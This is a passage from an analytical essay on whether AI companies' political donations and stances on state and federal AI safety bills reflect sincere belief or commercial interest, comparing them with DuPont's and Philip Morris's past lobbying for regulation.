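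The main cost to Leading the Future's donors has been money. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million by June, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Gifts that large could pay for themselves. If a founder holds $10 billion of AI stock and a law would cut its value by 10 percent, a $25 million gift would break even by making that law 2.5 percentage points less likely. A group that can frighten legislators might achieve that, so gifts of this size from people this rich are weak evidence of sincerity.

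### Gifts from employees

Employees' gifts are better evidence of sincere belief, because few of them could make financial sense. Suppose an engineer with $5 million of stock gives a candidate $3,500. Even if a law would change the stock's value by 10 percent, the gift would have to change the law's chance of passing by 0.7 percentage points to pay for itself, and no single gift of that size does. Ansolabehere and colleagues call this kind of giving consumption.

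Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 gifts from Anthropic employees directly to federal campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. Donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, which implies there were about 70 of them. OpenAI employees made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety. Mission Local's figures run through June and include gifts to super PACs. The table shows its figures for the main recipients that favour AI regulation. Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and Dream NYC is a super PAC that supported Alex Bores.

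| Recipient | From Anthropic employees | From OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|
| Public First PAC | $2.2 million (5 people) | none listed |
| Dream NYC | $790,000 (1 person) | $200,000 (1 person) |
| Alex Bores's campaign | $254,000 (45 people) | $86,000 (16 people) |
| Scott Wiener's campaign | about $200,000 (34 people) | $93,000 (17 people) |
| Guardrails Alliance | none listed | $205,000 (2 people) |

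The donations by OpenAI employees are the best evidence of sincere belief in these records. They gave about $584,000 to candidates and groups that want stricter rules, and much of it helped a candidate whom OpenAI's president was spending money to defeat. The employees had little to gain from this in their careers or their stock. Anthropic's employees supported the same side as their chief executive, so their gifts could partly reflect loyalty or a wish to fit in. Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, including $250,000 from one engineer to Public First.

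*Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) shows the same interest in state politics, at a time when the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules.

The donors are still a small and unusual group, so the donation records are very weak evidence of what most employees at these companies think. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors have strong opinions, money to give and presumably secure jobs. Transformer suggests that many were influenced by effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where they calculate the money will do the most good. (Employees of Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, gave to some of the same candidates.)

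Mission Local reports no large gifts to Leading the Future from OpenAI employees other than Brockman. That could mean that few of them share his views, but those who do may well have decided that a group with tens of millions of dollars doesn't need another $3,500.

A personal gift can be strategic too. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) points out that Brown's few earlier donations did not go to Republicans, and that the change came as Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration. The gift to Blackburn is less clearly strategic than the one to the super PAC, because she led the Senate effort in 2025 to remove a ban on state AI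 laws from a budget bill, and Brown could have supported her for that reason alone.

### Private and public advocacy

Much of Anthropic's advocacy is public. The company announced its gifts, and Amodei thanks Public First's Brad Carson in his essay for comments on a draft. The two organisations evidently discuss policy, and do so openly. Public First Action's anonymous donors leave a bigger gap in the public record, because nobody can compare their aims with the group's public statements.

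OpenAI's position is less clear. In February, after Anthropic's first gift, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told staff that the company would not make similar donations. He told Gold that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June after employees had complained about Leading the Future, says that the company has given nothing to super PACs and that Brockman's gifts are personal. It also says that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future and cannot see into its operations.

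Transformer found that the statement left things out. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. People in AI policy believe he also chose Josh Vlasto as one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that four organisations funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future said that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to the nonprofit.

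Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. Public records cannot settle the question because the nonprofit's donors are secret. The evidence for Lehane's early involvement is stronger, and it makes the claim of complete separation hard to accept for the group's first months.

The network's methods also count against the view that its spending is sincere. OpenAI's June statement says advocacy groups should not use astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. A group can believe its message and still spread it dishonestly, but using fake supporters gives the public less reason to trust its stated motives.

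### Beliefs that suit the believer

Developers could hold these beliefs sincerely and still have been influenced by the money. People tend to accept arguments that let them keep doing what they want, and to look harder for flaws in arguments that don't. A developer who does this is not lying, and would pass most of the tests above.

Selection can have the same effect without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a hundred researchers honestly disagree about whether powerful AI is too dangerous to build. Those who think it is will not start AI companies, and few will work for one. So nearly all the people who end up running the industry will believe that building powerful AI is justified, and many will have believed this before they had any money.

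Both camps believe that someone worse would take the lead in AI if they held back. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's description of its existence as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Leading the Future's backers say that if Americans slow down, China will take the lead. Either argument may be correct, but both allow the people who make them to keep building and investing, with no clear point at which to stop.

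Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the related argument that a sincere leader can still run a company that follows commercial incentives. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, was responding to Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder the company.

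One of Karpf's examples shows how this could happen without bad faith. Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and check its safety practices. Karpf points out that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the neighbouring desks will eventually apply for a job there. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they check, but the government requires banks to accept them and can fine banks that break the rules. Evaluators whom Anthropic accepts voluntarily could lose their independence even if everyone at the company wanted them to keep it.

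Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because in June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, including Anthropic's. The share offering is also weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. If Amodei believes that Anthropic does good only by staying at the frontier, he has a sincere reason to raise as much money as he can, though the same reasoning would justify almost any profitable decision.

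### When belief and interest conflict

Most people have mixed motives for their work, and a doctor who enjoys being well paid may still care about patients. It is therefore more useful to look at what Amodei and Brockman do when acting on their beliefs would hurt their own interests than to ask whether they are sincere.

Brockman faced such a choice in the autumn. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an intense backlash against his support for Leading the Future. By 1 October he had told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million because the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, attributes the decision to pressure from employees.

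Brockman may still believe everything he told Wired. He may also have concluded that the group was wasting his money, a defensible view after the primaries. But by his own account he stopped because the gifts were causing trouble at OpenAI, so peace within the company mattered more to him than acting on his belief.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It held to its position when the Pentagon threatened its contracts, but gave up its safety guarantee when competitors would not match it. The company seems more willing to lose a customer for its beliefs than to fall behind its rivals.

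## Whether developers' positions on bills follow their commercial interests

Bills are useful for testing motives because each imposes particular costs on particular companies, and developers often have to say in public whether they support it. The table shows the positions to expect from a developer with each motive. It includes two ways of protecting profits and two opposite beliefs because these differences lead to very different positions.

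| Motive | Should support | Should oppose | Should stay silent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting profits by avoiding costs | One lenient national law; rules it already meets | Release delays, lawsuits, strict audits | Rules that cost it little |
| Protecting profits by burdening competitors | Fixed costs that reach smaller firms; limits on foreign rivals | Exemptions for smaller firms | Rules that cover only the largest developers |
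| Keeping up with rivals | Rules that bind every frontier developer | Rules that a rival can escape | Issues its rivals ignore |
| Signalling | Popular, well-known bills | Little in public | Details of drafting, where it may ask for weaker terms in private |
| Belief that AI is dangerous | Strict rules, even at a cost to itself | Preemption without a strong federal law | Rules that have no bearing on serious risks |
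| Belief that delay is harmful | Preemption and quick releases | Strict rules, even ones that hurt its rivals more | Rules that don't slow development |

Some positions, such as supporting a law that requires what a developer already does, are consistent with almost every motive. A position is better evidence of motive when the bill would be expensive for the developer, or when letters and leaks show what the developer asked for in private.

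The next table summarises what the main developers did. A dash means that the developer has no well-documented position of its own.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Against | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Against unless amended | Against | Its owner, Elon Musk, in favour |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Against | In favour | – | Mildly favourable after it passed | – |
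| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | In favour of the weakened version | Critical at first, then in favour of the weakened version | Against, through trade groups | Against, through trade groups | – |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | In favour | In favour | – | – | – |
| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | In favour | Against | In favour | In favour | – |

### SB 1047: the expensive bill

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. California's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

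OpenAI, Google, Meta and trade groups representing large AI companies opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. A desire to avoid costs explains these positions well, since the bill would have exposed all three companies to lawsuits. They could not have used it to burden start-ups, because nearly all start-ups fell below the $100 million threshold. But someone could also have opposed the bill on principle. An article in Lawfare argued that it would have let California dictate AI development across the country, because so many leading developers are based there.

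Elon Musk endorsed the bill even though it would have covered xAI's largest models. It might also have slowed OpenAI and Google, which were ahead of xAI. But Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded the company, so he more likely endorsed the bill out of concern about AI's risks than to slow competitors.

Anthropic registered its position on the bill as "Support If Amended" and asked lawmakers to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to act before any harm had happened. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain of this.

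Amodei described these negotiations in a long post on 7 December 2026, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and recalled that the big companies hated this bill far more than most legislation. He says he wrote several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its author. He also wrote most of Anthropic's letter asking for amendments, and telephoned the governor.

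If this account is right, Anthropic weakened the bill to save it. The same amendments would have suited a company that wanted to avoid costs, and a letter full of doubts put little pressure on Newsom. But a company that cared only about costs could have joined its competitors in opposing a bill that was likely to fail anyway. Anthropic's conduct fits both a moderate belief in regulation and signalling, because the company gained a reputation for being reasonable about a law it never had to obey. Amodei was writing two years later, in answer to critics who doubted his company's commitment to regulation, so he had a reason to stress how hard he had worked.

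### The cheaper state laws

California's next attempt, SB 53, required much less. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed. The company already published a safety framework, so it had little to do to comply, and its endorsement is weak evidence of any motive. OpenAI's opposition is harder to explain, because it published a similar framework and would also have had little to do. It asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a comparable federal or European agreement. OpenAI may have opposed the bill despite its small burden because it feared that other states would pass slightly different versions,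 or because it thought states were the wrong regulators.

Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. The timing is easier to explain as signalling than as sincere support, because a company that wanted the law would have said so while lawmakers were still deciding.

There is better evidence from Europe that companies' public and private positions differ. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, but seem to have avoided opposing it in public, as one would expect of companies that wanted both a good reputation and a weak law. When the EU later published a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act was already law by then,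 so signing was partly a practical way to show regulators that a company was following it.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor cut these to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill in December 2025. Trade groups that Google and Meta belong to, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Tech:NYC, opposed the stricter version, so the companies didn't have to oppose it in their own names. Anthropic's Jack Clark also criticised that version, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the weaker one.

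AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* explains that Illinois's SB 315 builds on the California and New York laws and adds a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own policies, so a developer can still limit the burden by promising less. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed in May 2026, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026).

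OpenAI went from opposing SB 53 to supporting a stricter law in less than a year. One reason may be that complying with the stricter law would have added little cost. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws share the same main parts: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that already complied in two states would mostly have had to add the audit. The bill also had nearly unanimous support, so opposing it would have achieved little.

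OpenAI may also have hoped that similar state laws would add up to a national standard. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a push by states to create such a standard because Congress had not acted. Or OpenAI may have become more worried about AI. Its endorsement is consistent with all of these explanations and did not require it to give up much.

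Anthropic's push for bills in other states is harder to explain by self-interest. In his December post, Amodei says that after SB 53 became law, the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key role in Illinois. Developers usually complain that different rules in each state are expensive to follow, yet Anthropic was helping to create more of them. It may have hoped to push Congress into passing a national law, making the extra cost temporary. But Congress might have done nothing, and a company that only wanted to avoid costs would not have taken that risk.

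### Attempts to block state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. Its supporters wanted to prevent a "patchwork" of different state rules. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* notes that American lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of that year, the vast majority in the states. That count overstates the burden, because most bills never become law. The Center for American Progress (2025) warned that blocking state laws could "entrench industry power". The moratorium failed in the Senate that July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

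Companies can want preemption because they want simpler rules or fewer rules. A company that only wanted one set of rules instead of fifty could have asked Congress to write that set. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, but OpenAI, Google and Meta supported it, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta worked for it. They may have expected Congress to pass a national law later, and Google did say that it wanted a light federal framework. But they were willing to go without one in the meantime, which suggests that they wanted less regulation, not just simpler regulation.

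The desire to avoid costs explains companies' opposition to the state laws well, and so does a belief that delay is harmful. Rivalry is a much less convincing explanation because the laws applied to every large developer, so a company that worried only about falling behind its competitors had no special reason to fight them.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium, even though simpler rules would have saved it money, as they would have for OpenAI. Its position therefore went against at least one of its commercial interests. But the position also impressed people Anthropic wanted to impress, such as safety-minded staff and state lawmakers, so belief and signalling are both plausible explanations.

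In November 2025, after the Senate vote, Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill without first publishing the text, according to *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025). The following month President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. By June 2026, AP reported, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld any money, and state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

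In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that offered federal safety requirements in return for preempting state laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

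That June, Anthropic told Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). "Rigorous" could mean almost anything, so the statement alone did not show what Anthropic would accept in exchange for preemption.

### Chip export controls

Anthropic has long supported limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and export controls were among the main subjects of its lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei repeated that the United States should not relax these controls even while it seeks an agreement with China on AI safety.

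Anthropic's support for export controls on chips fits nearly every motive. It follows from Amodei's stated belief that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and it serves the company's interest in holding back Chinese competitors. It also helps the company look patriotic in Washington. The controls may even make computing power cheaper for American developers, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to buyers elsewhere.

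All American developers share these benefits, so a purely self-interested company might leave the lobbying to others, which weakens the commercial explanation a little. Lobbying for the controls also creates ill will with Nvidia, which opposes them and sells Anthropic computing power, but Anthropic's share of the benefits could easily outweigh that.

Nvidia's position is much easier to explain, because it lobbies against export controls on the chips it sells. Its executives may sincerely believe that the controls are bad for the United States, but the company's commercial interest is enough to predict its opposition.

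Cases where security and profit conflict would be better evidence of motive. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies majority-owned by Chinese groups, giving up some revenue. That fits a concern for security better than a commercial motive, though it also made Anthropic's lobbying more credible. The government's controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a poorer test. Axios describes a scramble to negotiate after the models went offline, but a company could sincerely support limits on chips for China and still object to losing all its customers.

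### The order on early access to models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 to request that developers give the government early access to their models, after postponing a similar order in May. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, and quotes Politico calling the change a victory for the AI industry.

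A shorter review could be worth a lot of money to a developer. Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $10 million a day until a better model replaces it 180 days later. If the replacement date doesn't move, a 90-day wait costs the developer $900 million and a 30-day wait costs $300 million. Profit is therefore a good explanation for wanting a shorter review, but a developer that thinks delay is harmful would also want one. Public reports don't show which companies asked for the change, so the change is evidence about the industry and not about any one developer.

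In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for the reviews, which the administration did not publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

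The companies may have agreed to the voluntary review without enthusiasm. The government had recently taken Anthropic's models offline and delayed a release by OpenAI, so refusing could have done them more harm than accepting. A shared review also suits companies that worry about their rivals, because none of them gains a head start if all of them wait.

Some smaller developers suspected that the framework would protect the largest ones. They feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed, which would hurt developers of open-weight models even though those developers faced no new duties. Others thought exempting open-weight models would help companies trying to catch up. Because the text is secret and the effect on competition is unclear, the framework is poor evidence that the large developers set out to burden their competitors.

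### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to congressional offices. The draft showed much more clearly what the company would accept in exchange for preemption.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document marked privileged and confidential and last edited on 29 September. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section, some blank penalties and an undecided title. The text does not mention Anthropic, so Rijo treated the connection as unverified, but Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had by then publicly discussed the draft as the company's own.

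The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and includes a $500 million revenue test. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and outside evaluators would assess their models every 180 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

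Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington to block the model. The court could suspend it for 45 days at first. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model has a 5 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 500, ten times the draft's threshold. A judge could still decide that a 5 percent chance is not an imminent danger and let the developer release the model.

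Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available, and said the omission made him "viscerally angry".

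The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though states would keep their laws on subjects such as child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Anthropic had supported all three frontier AI laws in some form, and the governor of Illinois had signed the last of them less than three months before the draft's final edit.

Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which already had sponsors from both parties. Both bills would override state frontier laws and require outside evaluators, but FRONTIER sets standards for the evaluators, while Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's draft also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because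 of catastrophic risk, and gives Commerce no power to tighten the rules later. Hashim considers its provisions on security and on the risks of automating AI research better than FRONTIER's.

Cimino defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that some members of Congress would not pass an AI safety law unless it also limited regulation, and that the thresholds came from existing California law. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

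Cimino compared the blocking power to how governments handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under American workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous AI model first and argue about it afterwards, and he thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of this.

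### What Amodei admitted

Anthropic's description of the draft changed. In October a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In his 7 December post, Amodei said it was not even a first draft of a bill. He said some congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's policy framework would look like in legal language, and his staff had tried to show them.

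Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes. His staff had made the text look like a complete bill, which people could easily misread if it leaked, and they had written the limits on state laws too broadly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reports that he said the team had gone beyond what it was meant to do. He said he had not read the document because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice, as he says he did with the text of SB 1047, and spent weeks talking to members of Congress.

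The post was a reply to Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders talked sensibly about safety laws but that people should now judge the company by its actions. It drew nearly 1.9 million views, and much of the criticism was the opposite of Bullock's. Some readers asked why the head of a private company was designing American law at all. Others accused Amodei of supporting strict rules to hurt developers of open models.

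That last accusation doesn't fit the leaked text well, because a developer trying to burden its competitors with regulation would have written something stricter. The low computing threshold would have covered more developers than California's law does, which could have raised rivals' costs. But the evaluators could have been cheap and undemanding, and the revenue test probably kept the heavier duties away from small companies.

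Avoiding costs fits much better. The draft would have replaced several state laws with one national standard and made it difficult for officials to take a model offline, a few months after Commerce had taken an Anthropic model offline. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, it would not have stopped the government from repeating what it did in June. It would still have limited the new power Anthropic was publicly asking Congress to create.

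Anthropic could also have sincerely believed that both AI and an unpredictable government were dangerous. A company with those beliefs might accept weaker rules to get protection from government abuse, or to win votes from members of Congress who dislike regulation. The FRONTIER Act is a problem for this defence, because a negotiator who wanted the strongest law that Congress would pass had no obvious reason to circulate something weaker than a bill with support from both parties.

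Signalling explains the contrast between what Anthropic said in public and what it circulated in private. In July the company had called for a government power to block dangerous models, which the draft technically provided but made hard to use. In June it had told Congress that only a rigorous law could justify preemption, and critics did not think the draft was rigorous enough. But if Amodei really had not read the draft, the contrast may not have been a deliberate strategy. A company's lawyers and lobbyists tend to protect it, and may produce a text that favours its interests without anyone deciding to put profit first.

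Amodei's ignorance of the text is only a partial excuse. The congressional offices that received it had no reason to think it differed from his views, and they could have used its wording in a real bill.

Amodei's November essay proposed much tougher legislation, including embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei has since said he will personally lobby in the states and in Washington over the coming months. The corrections he has described concern the limits on state laws and would leave in place the high bar for blocking a model.

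## What other industries show about companies that asked to be regulated

Leaks like the one in October are rare, so outsiders mostly know only what AI developers say publicly about regulation. More is known about older industries. DuPont asked for limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Philip Morris asked for a law regulating cigarettes, and ExxonMobil asked for a tax on carbon emissions. All three had fought regulation before, and historians, litigants and reporters have since learned a good deal about what they privately wanted.

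Meckling (2015) argues in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge* that a company's position on environmental rules depends on whether it expects to gain or lose from them and on how much pressure for regulation it sees.

| | Little pressure for regulation | Strong pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Company expects to lose from the rule | Opposes | Hedges |
| Company expects to gain from the rule | Stays out | Supports |

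A company that hedges expects some rule to come and works for a version it can live with. From outside, it looks much like a company that wants the rule, because both endorse regulation and offer to help write it. When the pressure for regulation drops, the hedging company should go back to opposing the rule because it would lose from it, while a company that would gain has no reason to.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

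Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap and nontoxic. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. At the time, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company first responded. DuPont and other producers paid for academic research, asked the government to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that the industries concerned employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Consumers didn't wait for the research, and Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975. Federal agencies then phased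 out most aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market as a result. The American producers also had too many factories, and for more than a decade CFC prices didn't rise faster than inflation.

DuPont already had some idea of what could replace CFCs. It spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified HFC-134a, later the leading alternative, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But no customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

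British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the pressure returned. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a review of the evidence and concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. One of them, Joe Steed, also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. That September DuPont announced that it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" and supported an international agreement to do so. It still saw no immediate hazard but said that, with the right incentives, producers could introduce substitutes in about five years.

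Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's managers understood how profitable a ban on CFCs could be. The managers expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with fewer companies able to make them. Suppose a producer sells 100 tonnes of a CFC at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 5 percent as profit, or $5,000. If a ban cuts its sales to 40 tonnes of a substitute at $7,000 a tonne, with a 15 percent margin, it earns $42,000. Refrigerator makers could tolerate the higher price because the chemical was a tiny part of their costs. But producers needed a government to create the market for substitutes by banning the cheaper CFCs.

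DuPont also needed the rule to be international. Another American ban would have helped its European competitors again, and the company would support a treaty only if it was assured that this wouldn't happen. *Du Pont*, a critic's case study, quotes the company's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 2000. The following March, DuPont's chairman was still refusing to stop production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Three weeks later, after an international panel reported that ozone was already falling over populated areas, DuPont announced a complete phase-out. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but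 managers had settled the commercial question two years earlier. One executive argued that if DuPont didn't announce first, a competitor would get the credit.

Both the science and the profits favoured phasing out CFCs, so we can't tell from DuPont's decision which mattered more. Its behaviour over HCFCs, substitutes that damaged ozone less than CFCs did, is a better test. DuPont had hoped HCFCs would meet up to 40 percent of future demand. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, the company told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. It accepted limits on the most harmful HCFCs only in 1991, after Congress had imposed some limits itself.

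The rule worked anyway. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline to the end of 1995. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the Montreal Protocol halted 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Falkner says the producers' support was more than public relations. Thirteen of them set up joint programmes to test substitutes when they could have tried to sabotage the treaty country by country, and DuPont committed more than $45 million to finding alternatives in 1989 alone.

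By asking for a modest limit on CFCs, DuPont helped start a process it couldn't control, and it did not get everything it had hoped for. It had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. Congress taxed the windfall from selling scarce CFCs, and electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, instead of buying DuPont's next solvent.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

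Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, fought the Food and Drug Administration's 1996 rule, the agency's first attempt to regulate tobacco. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2000. A year later the company published a paper asking Congress to give the agency new powers over cigarettes, and it supported such legislation until Congress passed it in June 2009.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) describes the conditions Philip Morris set. The FDA could require safer designs, but not ones that made cigarettes much less enjoyable for adults, and it could not ban cigarettes. The final law stopped the agency from banning cigarettes or reducing nicotine to zero. It also banned every flavouring except menthol, an exemption widely seen as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. But the law lacked a protection the industry had considered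 essential, a rule against requiring changes that would make cigarettes unacceptable to adult smokers. Philip Morris supported the law anyway, so the company seems to have really wanted it to pass.

Internal documents released through litigation help explain why. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, found that the company wanted to repair a bad reputation that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It also hoped regulation would help it in court. According to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005), the company ran polls that offered people two extreme choices, which made the public appear to agree with it.

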